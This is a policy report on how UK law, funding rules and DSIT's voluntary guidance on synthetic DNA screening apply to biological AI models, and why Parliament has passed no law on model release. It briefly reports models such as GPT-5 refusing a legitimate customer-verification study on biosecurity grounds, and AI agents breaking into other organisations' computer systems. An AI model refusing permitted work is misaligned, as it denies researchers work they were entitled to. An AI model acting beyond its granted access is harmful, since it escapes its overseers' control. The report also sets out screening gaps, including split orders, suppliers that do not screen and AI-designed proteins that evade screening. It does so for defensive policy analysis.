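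Schedule 5 covers some genetic material as well as whole organisms. Synthetic DNA counts if it can encode an infectious form of a listed virus, but the same sequence in a computer file does not. Someone who downloaded the model, designed a variant and had the DNA made could therefore become subject to Part 7 when the DNA reached their premises.

Because the Schedule lists particular organisms, it might not cover a newly designed pathogen that bears little resemblance to any of them. It would generally still cover a modified version of a listed virus if that version could seriously harm people. Ministers can add a new pathogen by order, but they would first have to know that it existed.

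Part 8 of the same Act allows ministers to prohibit the disclosure of information about enriching uranium. Part 7 contains no similar power for pathogens, so a court would have little reason to interpret it as banning the sharing of biological information.

#### Export controls

Export law comes closest to covering the model itself, because it applies to software and technology as well as goods. In Great Britain the main rules are the Export Control Order 2008 and a 2009 EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. Under the regulation, exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people in other countries. Posting a model's weights on a website that people abroad can access probably counts as exporting.

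The university would need a licence if the model were on the control list. The list contains many human and animal pathogens, certain genetic material and the technology "required" to develop or produce them. Technology means specific information, and it is "required" only if it is peculiarly responsible for the controlled result. A general protein model would probably not be covered. The university's model is more likely to be covered because it concerns particular viruses that may be on the list, but it predicts the effects of mutations and doesn't explain how to produce anything.

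A lawyer might instead classify the weights as software. The nearest entry comes from the Australia Group, an association of governments, including the UK's, that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. It covers software for automated DNA synthesisers that can design and build functional genetic elements from sequence data. The university's model was not made for such a machine, so this entry probably doesn't apply either.

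If the model were on the list, the university would look for an exemption. Controls don't apply to technology or software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further sharing. Once the weights are freely available, another scientist can share them without a licence. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the first upload. The university could argue that publishing the model places it in the public domain. The government could reply that the model has to be public before the export, because otherwise anyone could avoid the controls by publishing the controlled information.

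A Dutch case tested this argument under the same EU regulation. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing research on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He obtained one but challenged the requirement. A district court ruled against him in 2013, holding that the research did not qualify for the exemptions. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence. British courts would not have to follow a Dutch decision, but the case shows that a government can make a serious argument for licensing a scientific publication.

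The other exemption is for basic scientific research, which means work done mainly to gain fundamental knowledge and not primarily directed at a practical aim. The university's vaccine project has a practical aim, so it might not qualify. The exemption also covers technology but not software, so the outcome could depend on which of the two the model's weights are.

Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 prevents ministers from using an order to restrict ordinary scientific communication, or to stop people making information public, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it needs to. Ministers could still try to add dangerous biological models to the control list, but they would have to justify the restriction, and a narrow rule for a few high-risk capabilities would be easier to defend than one for biological models in general.

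An item that isn't on the list can also need a licence if the exporter knows or has grounds to suspect that it may be intended for use in weapons of mass destruction, or if the government has told the exporter so. In principle, an official who learned of the university's plans could trigger this rule by writing to the university before the release. This may be the strongest power the government already has over an individual model. But the rule depends on an intended end use, and a public upload has no particular recipient. No published British decision appears to have applied the rule to the open release of a model.

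Export law therefore leaves the university unsure whether it needs a licence. It could apply for one and get an official answer, but a group that believes its work is ordinary vaccine research has little reason to apply. The government has no routine way of learning about the model before its release, so if a licence was needed, officials would probably find out only after people had made copies.

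### What research funders can require

Funders can intervene much earlier, because they see a proposal before the model exists. UKRI's *Managing risks of research misuse policy* presents a joint statement by the large medical charity the Wellcome Trust and the two UKRI research councils that fund biotechnology and medical research. The funders acknowledge that people could misuse some research results to cause great harm. They first adopted the joint policy in 2005, long before the current biological models. They ask applicants to consider the risk of misuse in their proposals, and referees and funding committees to watch for it.

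UKRI's updated statement on research with potential misuse risk applies more widely. The duty it places on researchers and their institutions depends on what their research could lead to, whether it produces a virus, a dataset or a model. It can therefore apply to our hypothetical university without mentioning AI.

The duty is usefully broad, but it leaves scientists to judge when a model is too risky to publish and whether managed access would be enough. Most of the practical guidance available to them is about materials. UKRI's page on the joint policy directs them to the government's guidance on ordering synthetic DNA, but to nothing equivalent on releasing model weights. A group with no biosecurity training could follow the policy in good faith and still fail to recognise that its model is too risky to publish.

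UKRI enforces its policies as a funder. It can turn down a proposal, attach conditions to a grant, or suspend payments and reclaim money if an institution breaks the terms. These are serious threats to a university that depends on public grants, and UKRI can use them without proving criminal intent. But UKRI doesn't regulate AI models, and it can't prosecute the scientists or make a website remove the weights. Reclaiming a grant also wouldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded.

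Another weakness is that referees check for misuse risks at the proposal stage, when the scientists may not know what their model will be able to do. The release may come several years later, and the risk depends heavily on what the finished model can do and on whether its weights are open. The check is therefore most useful if someone repeats it before publication.

UKRI's general principles on research data also encourage researchers to publish, because they treat publicly funded data as a public good that scientists should share with as few restrictions as possible. The principles allow for legal, ethical and commercial limits, so a scientist can comply with them and still withhold a dangerous model. But sharing is the default, and anyone who wants to restrict access has to justify it.

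Funding conditions also don't apply to many developers. Companies that rely on private investment and laboratories abroad have no UKRI grant to lose. Epoch AI found that about one in five models in its survey was adapted from an existing one, and adapting a model can be cheap enough for a group to do without a dedicated grant.

RAND plans to offer an online calculator as part of its observatory. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. This could give a university group the practical advice that the funders' policies lack, and a funder could ask for the result before publication. RAND stresses that the calculator will not certify a model as safe, and using it will be voluntary.

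## What does the 2024 DNA screening guidance ask for, and does voluntary screening work?

Users of a biological model generally still have to order DNA, regardless of how developers release the model. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published on 8 October 2024, explains how DNA manufacturers should check those orders. The guidance is voluntary, but it also describes some existing legal duties.

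The guidance covers everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic nucleic acid in the UK. This includes providers (which make and sell DNA or RNA), vendors (which buy it from providers and resell it), manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, and scientists who order or handle the material. Nobody has to register, and the guidance doesn't provide for inspections or penalties. A provider that follows it is supposed to say so on its website.

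### Checking the customer

DSIT wants providers to collect each customer's name and address and a statement of what the DNA is for, even when the order is harmless. If the customer is an organisation, the provider also needs the name of a person authorised to order DNA for it.

The provider then asks for at least one more piece of evidence. This can be the name of the institution's biosafety officer, a publication history, a VAT number or an ORCID identifier, a number unique to each researcher. The provider keeps the information for repeat orders and asks the customer to update it at least every 18 months.

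These requirements are modest. Anyone can register for an ORCID identifier for free, so the details are useful only if the provider verifies them. DSIT tells providers to verify customers' identity but mostly lets them decide how thoroughly.

### Checking the sequence

Providers should also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical "letters" of DNA and RNA) for sequences of concern. DSIT ties these mainly to pathogens and toxins that UK law already regulates. The main lists are Schedule 5 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the more dangerous groups of animal pathogens, the two highest hazard groups in workplace safety law, and the export control list.

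DSIT recommends a method called "best match". Screening software divides the ordered sequence into short overlapping windows and searches a database for the closest match to each one. If the closest match comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software reports a hit. DSIT makes an exception for sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism.

The software compares DNA in windows of 50 nucleotides and proteins in windows of 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A cell reads three nucleotides for each amino acid it adds to a protein, so 16 amino acids correspond to 48 nucleotides. The software compares proteins as well as DNA because different triplets of nucleotides can code for the same amino acid, so two quite different DNA sequences can produce an identical protein. Reading can start at the first, second or third nucleotide and run along either strand of the DNA,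 so the software checks all six possible readings, called reading frames.

DSIT chose best match to reduce false alarms. Dangerous and harmless bacteria share many genes for basic functions, so a system that reacted to any resemblance would constantly flag ordinary orders. Providers can use a different method if they judge it better.

DSIT acknowledges some gaps in the method. A customer can join short pieces of DNA into a longer one, so DSIT encourages providers to look at all of a customer's sequences together, including those under 50 nucleotides. But a provider can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere, so DSIT asked researchers and industry to work on ways to detect orders split between companies without breaching data protection law or exposing trade secrets. It also asked them to develop a secure database of sequences of concern and to work out which pathogen sequences are harmless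 enough to ignore.

### Suspicious orders and records

When an order gets a hit, the provider tells the customer and checks that the order is legitimate. The provider doesn't have to refuse the order, because vaccine researchers often need DNA from dangerous pathogens.

DSIT lists signs that should make a provider suspicious when an order contains a sequence of concern. The customer might be unable to explain plausibly what the sequence is for, refuse to prove their identity, insist on an unusual form of payment or ask the provider to mislabel the package. The provider should then ask more about the intended use. If it still has concerns, it should refuse the order and contact the Metropolitan Police.

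Providers should keep customers' details for at least three years. For orders containing sequences of concern, they should also keep the sequence, the screening results, any follow-up and the reasons for accepting or refusing the order. These records could help investigators trace the source of a pathogen, even if the provider noticed nothing wrong at the time.

### Benchtop synthesisers

When a laboratory makes its own DNA on a benchtop machine, there is no order for an outside company to check. DSIT therefore asks manufacturers to build sequence screening into the machines and restrict their use to authorised people. If a machine can make sequences of concern, the manufacturer should check that customers are legitimate before selling it to them, and keep track of the machine if it changes hands.

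Some machines work only with chemicals that the manufacturer sells. DSIT says the manufacturer should check the people who buy those chemicals, including those who bought their machines before the guidance existed. This gives the manufacturer some continuing control, because a machine is of little use once the chemicals run out.

DSIT also warns manufacturers against storing certain lists of dangerous sequences on the machine in a form that users could extract, because they could help an attacker. It encourages manufacturers to make machines log what they produce.

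### What the law already requires

The guidance combines advice to companies with legal duties that apply mostly to their customers. The table separates them.

| Situation | What DSIT recommends | What the law already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | The provider checks the customer and screens the sequence | No explicit duty to screen |
| DNA covered by Schedule 5 | The provider asks for proof that the customer has notified the Home Office | The customer notifies the Home Office before keeping or using it |
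| DNA that could produce a listed animal pathogen | For the more dangerous groups, the provider asks for proof of a licence | The customer holds a licence from the Health and Safety Executive |
| DNA that is hazardous to health | The provider follows up any hit | The employer assesses the risk and controls exposure |
| DNA or equipment going abroad | The exporter checks whether it needs a licence | The exporter obtains a licence for controlled items |
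| A suspicious order | The provider refuses it and contacts the police | No reporting duty specific to DNA sellers |

DSIT's guidance can obscure this division by saying that a provider "must" ask for proof of Home Office notification. The statutory duty is to notify, and it falls on whoever keeps the material. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) found that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA providers to screen their customers, although anti-terrorism laws create some implicit obligations.

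A British company could therefore sell DNA without screening orders and not break any screening law. If it made Schedule 5 DNA on its own premises, it would probably have to notify the Home Office itself, but without screening it might not realise what it had made.

### One order, from start to dispatch

Suppose a start-up wants to make a laundry detergent that works in cold water. It orders a gene of 1,200 nucleotides for a grease-removing enzyme found in a soil bacterium.

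The start-up has not used this provider before. It gives its name and address, the name of the scientist authorised to place the order, its purpose and its VAT number. The provider confirms that the company exists and that the details match.

The provider's software then screens the gene. If the window moves along one nucleotide at a time, there are 1,151 windows of 50 nucleotides to compare. The six reading frames add about 2,300 windows of 16 amino acids. For most windows, the closest match comes from the soil bacterium. A few also resemble an enzyme from a regulated bacterium, but the soil bacterium's version is a closer match, so the software reports no hit.

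The provider makes the gene, sends it to the start-up's laboratory and keeps the start-up's details for at least three years. If the start-up keeps ordering, the provider asks it to update its information within 18 months. The start-up doesn't need to notify the Home Office about this gene. When it puts the gene into a living microbe, the law on genetically modified organisms applies, whether or not the provider screened the order.

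The checks on an order like this are cheap. Acelas and colleagues cite recent estimates for orders longer than 200 nucleotides of £0.95 to check the customer and £0.10 to check the sequence. The estimates rise to £73 and £0.53 when the software reports a hit, because someone has to investigate the customer. If that had happened here, the start-up could probably have explained its order easily, but it would have waited longer for its gene.

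### How many companies follow the guidance

DSIT commissioned RAND Europe to find out how widely people in the UK had adopted screening since October 2024. It sent separate online questionnaires to users and providers. The users' questionnaire took about 20 minutes and covered current practice and what made screening easier or harder. The deadline was 30 January 2026.

In July 2026 the UK government said the findings would inform updates to its approach. Neither the government nor RAND Europe appears to have published the findings by early December. RAND Europe had told participants that it would publish their answers only in aggregate, so it could release the overall results without breaking its promise of anonymity.

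When the survey results come out, they may overstate uptake, because participation was voluntary and companies that ignore the guidance had little reason to complete a 20-minute survey. RAND Europe tried to reduce this problem by promising that nobody would be penalised for admitting to limited screening and that DSIT would not see individual answers. But the survey still relied on companies' own accounts of their screening. A better test would be to place realistic orders with providers, under official supervision, and count how many orders they question. The survey also covered providers based in the UK, but British laboratories can order from abroad.

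International evidence suggests that voluntary screening works best among companies that already want to do it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have committed to checking both sequences and customers. But Acelas and colleagues judge that adoption remains limited and that cost is a major barrier. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) also describes uneven uptake around the world, and finds that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, face no explicit requirement to screen.

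More than two years after the guidance, nobody outside government can say what share of the DNA that British laboratories buy comes from companies that screen. DSIT has defined good practice, but there is no public evidence that its guidance changed what companies do.

### What screening costs

Published estimates of the cost of screening differ widely, mainly because they cover different kinds of work.

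| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* | An order under the 2010 US screening framework, as reported by respondents to a US consultation | About $15 |
| Acelas and colleagues, citing recent work | An order longer than 200 nucleotides | £0.95 for the customer and £0.10 for the sequence |
| Acelas and colleagues, citing recent work | An order that sequence screening has flagged | £73 for the customer and £0.53 for the sequence |
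| Acelas and colleagues' own test | A first review of a customer who ordered a sequence of concern | $14.04 by hand, $1.18 with AI |

*Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, an account of the earlier American framework, attributes the $15 screening cost largely to the need for someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics to interpret the hits. That cost had stayed flat while the price of DNA fell, so screening took up a growing share of what customers paid.

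AI may make flagged orders much cheaper to check. Acelas and colleagues asked five language models and two human experts to check the same 41 researchers, who had supposedly ordered sequences of concern. They had to establish where each person worked, whether the institution was genuine and whether the email address belonged to it. They also checked sanctions lists and looked for earlier work that might explain the order. The best model made the right choice 90.2% of the time and the humans 89.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking with AI cost $1.18 per customer, including the time of a person who reviewed the evidence and decided what to do with the order.

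The test was easier than catching a determined impostor, because the researchers built the profiles from real scientists' publications and patents, and the models never had to detect an invented identity. The lead author judged the answers and could often tell whether a model or a person had written them. One author works for Aclid, a company that sells compliance software to DNA providers. The researchers had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Still, collecting public information about a customer is repetitive work, and the saving is large enough to justify a trial at a real provider.

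### What screening might be worth

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a cost-benefit analysis of DNA screening for the UK in December 2025. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, cites a UK-focused analysis (apparently this one) that found about £3.50 of benefit for every £1 of cost. At that ratio, compulsory screening would still just cover its costs if the benefits were 70% lower than estimated.

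The ratio is only as reliable as the estimates of the benefits. Economists can ask companies what screening costs, but they can't observe how often it prevents an engineered outbreak. They have to assume how likely such an outbreak is, how much damage it would do and how much screening would reduce the risk. A small change in the assumed probability of a very costly event can change the ratio a great deal.

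Evidence from a wider group of researchers would also help. Twist Bioscience, an American DNA manufacturer, credits Paul-Enguerrand Fady and Cassidy Nelson with co-writing the analysis's annexes, and both also worked on the AI study with Acelas. Their think tank had already recommended a legal duty to screen. The figures may still be right, but these connections are a good reason for the government to check them.

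In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's assessment of the analysis. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records Lord Vallance's reply of 11 February. He said the think tank had presented the analysis to DSIT and the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel in January, and that DSIT was still monitoring the uptake and effectiveness of its guidance. He didn't say whether ministers accepted the figures or what they thought of compulsory screening.

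RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares voluntary and compulsory screening directly. It models costs and benefits over ten years for three policies:

| Policy | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding and procurement | About €1.1 billion |
| Compulsory screening across the EU | About €4.6 billion |

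RAND estimates that the compulsory policy produces about €6 of benefit for every €1 of cost. The costs include compliance and the value of legitimate research that screening might delay, alter, prevent or drive out of the EU. RAND assumed that checking whether a flagged order is legitimate costs €100, although some companies put the figure nearer $20. It also allowed for attackers who try repeatedly or buy from outside the EU.

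The estimated benefit of compulsory screening is about 24 times that of voluntary guidance, largely because someone whose order is refused can try another company. Suppose an attacker approaches five companies at random, and any company that screens refuses the order without telling anyone else. If half of all companies screen, the attacker has a 97% chance of finding one that doesn't. The chance is still 41% if 90% screen, and falls to 5% if 99% do. The last few companies to adopt screening therefore make a large difference, and they are the least likely to adopt it under voluntary guidance.

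These figures are for Europe, and the benefits for a single smaller country could be quite different. RAND acknowledges that its results are sensitive to assumptions about how well screening works and how much research delays cost. It received funding for the study from Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work. The ranking of the three policies is more convincing than the exact sums, because it rests partly on the point that an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

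### AI-designed proteins and the repair to screening software

Even a company that screens every order can miss a dangerous sequence that looks unfamiliar. In a study published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern on a computer, then tested whether screening software recognised them. The software missed some of them.

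Best match is vulnerable to such changes because the closest match for a short window of an altered protein may be an unrelated, harmless protein. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that the industry's current software relied largely on this kind of comparison.

Wittmann and colleagues also made targeted changes to existing screening software to address the weakness they had found. Francesco Aprile of Imperial College London said these changes had significantly improved detection.

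The results don't show that the altered proteins would have been dangerous. Krasnogor pointed out that the study had not considered whether anyone could build them, and that making a useful quantity of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs might fail in practice. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought people should be aware of the problem but not alarmed by it. He said it would be harder in future to predict whether an entirely new protein would be harmful. The repair helps with altered versions of known proteins, but a new one might not resemble any known dangerous protein.

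This matters for the UK because DSIT recommends the best match method. The guidance also allows any method that the provider judges superior, so providers can install better software without waiting for the guidance to be revised. But it doesn't require them to upgrade, so two companies could both claim to follow it while one used the repaired software and the other used an older version that missed the altered proteins.

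### The promise to decide

The UK government gave itself 12 months from July 2026 to decide whether to keep the screening guidance voluntary or make it statutory, which would mean backing it with an Act or regulations so that the state could enforce it. It made this promise six days before the change of prime minister, so the decision is now up to Burnham's government.

The following month, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that ministers were looking at new legislation on biological weapons. Its unnamed sources said one option was to amend existing law to make companies that produce DNA confirm that their customers are legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Those are the main elements of the 2024 guidance, so companies that already follow it would have relatively little to change. The sources described only options, which the government did not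 confirm, although the headline said that Britain "plans" safeguards. A spokesperson said only that ministers were considering what more might be needed and that "we are not standing still".

Bloomberg's sources did not say which law ministers might amend. Part 7 of the 2001 Act is an obvious candidate because it already covers some synthetic DNA. But it regulates premises where people keep dangerous material, so ministers would have to add duties for companies that mostly sell harmless DNA.

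No decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. The Cabinet Office did not mention compulsory screening when it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October. The government had until July 2027 to keep its promise.

Other countries are also moving beyond voluntary guidance. A new US policy requires screening for federally funded research but does not cover other buyers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The EU Biotech Act, which was still a draft in July 2026, would make screening compulsory across the bloc.

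### The case for making screening compulsory

Companies that screen pay the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a post about a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, describes this as a collective action problem. A company that skips the checks can sell DNA more cheaply and deliver it sooner. The incentive to skip them grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the labour cost of screening does not fall. A legal duty to screen would remove this advantage, at least among companies subject to British law.

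Voluntary guidance may also help an attacker choose a supplier. DSIT asks companies that follow its recommendations to say so on their websites, which lets responsible customers find them, but a missing statement could point an attacker towards a company that doesn't screen. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that policies should leave bad actors unsure which providers might let an order through. If every provider had to screen, a missing statement would reveal much less.

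Support for mandatory screening extends well beyond biosecurity researchers. According to IFP, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the Nobel prize-winning protein designer David Baker both signed a public letter asking the US Congress to require it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also reports industry support. Some of this support is self-interested, though that doesn't make mandatory screening bad policy. Companies that already screen would gain from a rule that raised their competitors' costs, and AI companies may prefer a control that falls on someone else's product.

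### The objections

Cost is the most common objection. It is a weak one for ordinary orders, which are estimated to cost about £1 each to screen. The burden would be greater for a small provider with many flagged orders, because it has fewer orders over which to spread a specialist's salary. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, where large companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. AEI argues that a uniform standard would put companies on equal terms and let them benefit from economies of scale. The government could also reduce the burden on small companies by providing a free screening service or a shared database.

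Foreign suppliers are a more serious problem. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that a national mandate could lead customers to buy from cheaper companies abroad that don't have to screen. British providers would lose business, and customers could still get DNA without screening. The Straits Times also reports that British regulation has limited effect without coordination with other major centres of DNA synthesis.

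A duty on buyers, like the one Blair and Hague proposed, would answer part of this objection, because it could apply wherever the provider was based. UKRI could start by requiring the researchers it funds to use a provider that screens. RAND's European estimates suggest that such a funding condition would achieve much more than guidance but much less than a general law. A terrorist would ignore either rule, but a general law would make it an offence to buy from a company that doesn't screen, so the police could act without first having to prove a plan to make a weapon.

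Foreign rules may also reduce the problem. Hopkins argues that American market-access requirements could spread screening to other countries, because companies that want to sell to American customers would have to comply. If the EU passes its law as well, few large providers could ignore screening. Britain would then gain less from acting alone, but its companies would also face fewer unregulated competitors. RAND estimated that wider international adoption would raise the net benefits of an EU law by about half.

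Critics can also object to false alarms, since most people who order a sequence of concern have a good reason and a compulsory system would mostly investigate innocent scientists. If nearly all the £0.95 average cost of checking customers comes from orders that cost £73 each to investigate, about one order in 77 leads to such an investigation. This rough calculation combines separately cited estimates, but it suggests that most customers would rarely notice the checks, although researchers who work on dangerous pathogens would face them often. A provider could approve an established laboratory in advance for particular sequences, so that its scientists don't have to justify every order.

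A law that specifies a screening method could become outdated. If Parliament had written best match into an Act in 2024, providers might have had to keep using it after Wittmann and colleagues exposed its weakness. A law could instead require software to detect a set proportion of sequences in a confidential test, and let officials update the test as design tools improve. Hopkins recommends building on capability-based benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The test would also need to penalise excessive false alarms, because otherwise software that flagged every order would pass.

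The UK still has some preparation to do before it could enforce a standard like this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop for DSIT in October 2023, and Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, describe the four stages it recommended. The government would first issue guidance, then provide shared databases and other support, then develop performance standards and practice attacks, and finally introduce a legal duty with financial incentives. DSIT completed the first stage by issuing guidance in 2024, but left others to develop the database. The UK government's July 2026 account of its work on responsible innovation lists neither a shared database nor a performance test.

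The government could still legislate before finishing that work, because a basic duty to check customers, keep records and report suspicious orders doesn't depend on solving every technical problem. Many companies already do these things. Ministers could add a performance standard by regulation once officials had a reliable test. Publishing the survey results first would show how many British companies the basic duty would affect.

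## Why has the UK not put limits on model release into law?

The government has set a deadline for deciding whether to make DNA screening compulsory, but no date for a law on AI models. Labour promised such a law in 2024. Two years later, ministers said they would consider legislation if their voluntary arrangements stopped working. Ministers have given some of their reasons publicly. There are hints of others in government documents, and critics have inferred more.

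### The bill that never came

Rishi Sunak's government set out the original policy in March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and transparency, in their own fields. It created no AI regulator and put no new duties on developers. Ministers argued that new legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed.

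The government's position had shifted a little by February 2024, when it responded to the consultation on the white paper. It now expected every country to legislate eventually, once people understood the risks better, and it discussed binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It also defined a category of "highly capable narrow AI", giving biology as an example field, but its case for binding duties centred on general-purpose models.

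Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out plans for the session of Parliament, the new government said only that it would seek to establish legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", and it named no bill. Most specialised biological models would probably have fallen outside that description, because they are small and come from universities.

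In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. That might have given AISI a legal right to test models, a right it still lacked two years later.

The bill never reached Parliament. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer with his own bill to regulate AI, wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) that ministers had spoken of a draft by the end of 2024 and later of a consultation, but had produced neither after 20 months. The consultation would also have been narrow. According to a witness in committee evidence published by UK Parliament, the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

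In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a broader AI bill in the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety. That session began in May 2026 without an AI bill. On 4 June Lord Holmes opened a short Lords debate on whether there was a case for an AI law covering every sector, and said there was (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A legal commentary on Mondaq in September found no progress on AI legislation under Andy Burnham either.

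### What ministers have said since August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Reuters then asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether Britain would force companies to submit models for testing before release. According to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*, he said that if "the right mechanism and lever changes in time" and regulation seemed likely to help, "of course, we will look at it". He also warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism" when the priority was public safety. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* treated this as one of the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to legislate. But Narayan didn't say what would count as failure of the voluntary approach, so nobody could later show that his condition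 had been met.

Pressure from Parliament grew in September, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill (one proposed by an individual member, not the government). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drafted it. The bill would ban any AI system able to seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities (Mondaq, 2026). It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

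The bill would do little about biological models, because a tool that predicts how a virus might escape immunity doesn't neutralise any human authority, however dangerous its predictions. The Commons was due to debate the bill at second reading on 13 November. Public reporting doesn't make the outcome clear, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and nothing ministers said later in the month suggested they had changed their minds.

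On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, made a broader proposal for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risk and stronger independent oversight. Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a reply had passed without any commitments. The reply on 20 November emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

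Narayan sounded firmer in October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech at Imperial College London, and he told developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system." But the legal changes he had in mind were modest. The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Woollacott reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that even this change was only under consideration and might apply to operators of essential services, not AI companies.

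Burnham went furthest on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons select committees. He had just received a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he calls for international agreement on four principles, which his office described as guardrails:

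- People can control AI systems, tell when something is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The fourth guardrail is the closest Burnham has come to a principle on model release. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he says developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, this is an argument for managed access and against open weights, because nobody can keep a freely downloadable file from bad actors. But 10 Downing Street did not mention open weights or biological models in its statement, and it asked companies to act responsibly without proposing to require it.

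When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter reports no timetable for domestic legislation, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the November 2027 G20 summit. He also said the cyber bill offered a way to add some requirements but didn't deal with all the problems AI raises.

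### Growth and the life sciences

Ministers say they want AI to drive economic growth, but they don't give this as their reason for not legislating. Narayan made the fullest public defence of the government's approach in February 2026, in evidence recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said people too often saw innovation and safety as a trade-off, and that he was more interested in where they overlapped. He also named AI for science as one of Britain's strengths.

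Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that expert witnesses to the same inquiry called the government's approach "deregulatory". It also reports that Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, described the government's outlook as "commercial-focused". The 2023 Biological Security Strategy supports this reading for biology, because its measures of responsible innovation are mainly economic.

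A badly designed law could harm the many small companies and university groups in Britain that build protein models for drug discovery, since few of them could afford a long approval process for every new version. But life sciences companies still invest in Britain even though they already face some of the strictest rules in the economy. They need a licence to sell a medicine and must follow safety law when they handle pathogens.

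Ministers have also been willing to regulate AI when they considered a harm serious enough. Narayan told the committee that the government was creating a distinct criminal liability for developers whose models can produce child sexual abuse material. It had also sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to cover chatbots that fell outside online safety law. The government wanted growth just as much when it took those steps, so concern about growth helps to explain why ministers would want a narrow law, but not why they have no law on release at all.

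Lord Holmes calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. His example is the financial regulator's "sandbox", where companies test new products under supervision. Just under a hundred jurisdictions have copied it. The sandbox is a good example of regulation that helps business, but sandboxes usually relax rules for a time, so they are weaker evidence of how companies would react to a new duty.

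### Rules that could go out of date

The reason ministers have given most consistently is that fixed rules might not suit AI as it develops. Conservative ministers argued this in 2023 and 2024, and Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where AI was going. He preferred to identify a specific harm, check whether existing law covered it and fill the gap if it didn't. Most regulators would check compliance after a product's release, while AISI would work with the largest developers beforehand.

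Events have partly supported ministers' position. If Parliament had passed a law in 2023, it might have focused on chatbots' answers and overlooked agents that can run specialised biological tools. The DNA screening guidance shows the same danger on a smaller scale, since researchers found a weakness in its recommended method within a year of publication.

The government's objection was always to legislating too early, and in 2024 it said it needed to understand the risks better first. It now understands them much better, largely because of AISI's testing, and in July 2026 ministers acknowledged gaps in biological security regulation. If they still think it is too early to legislate, they haven't said what more they need to know.

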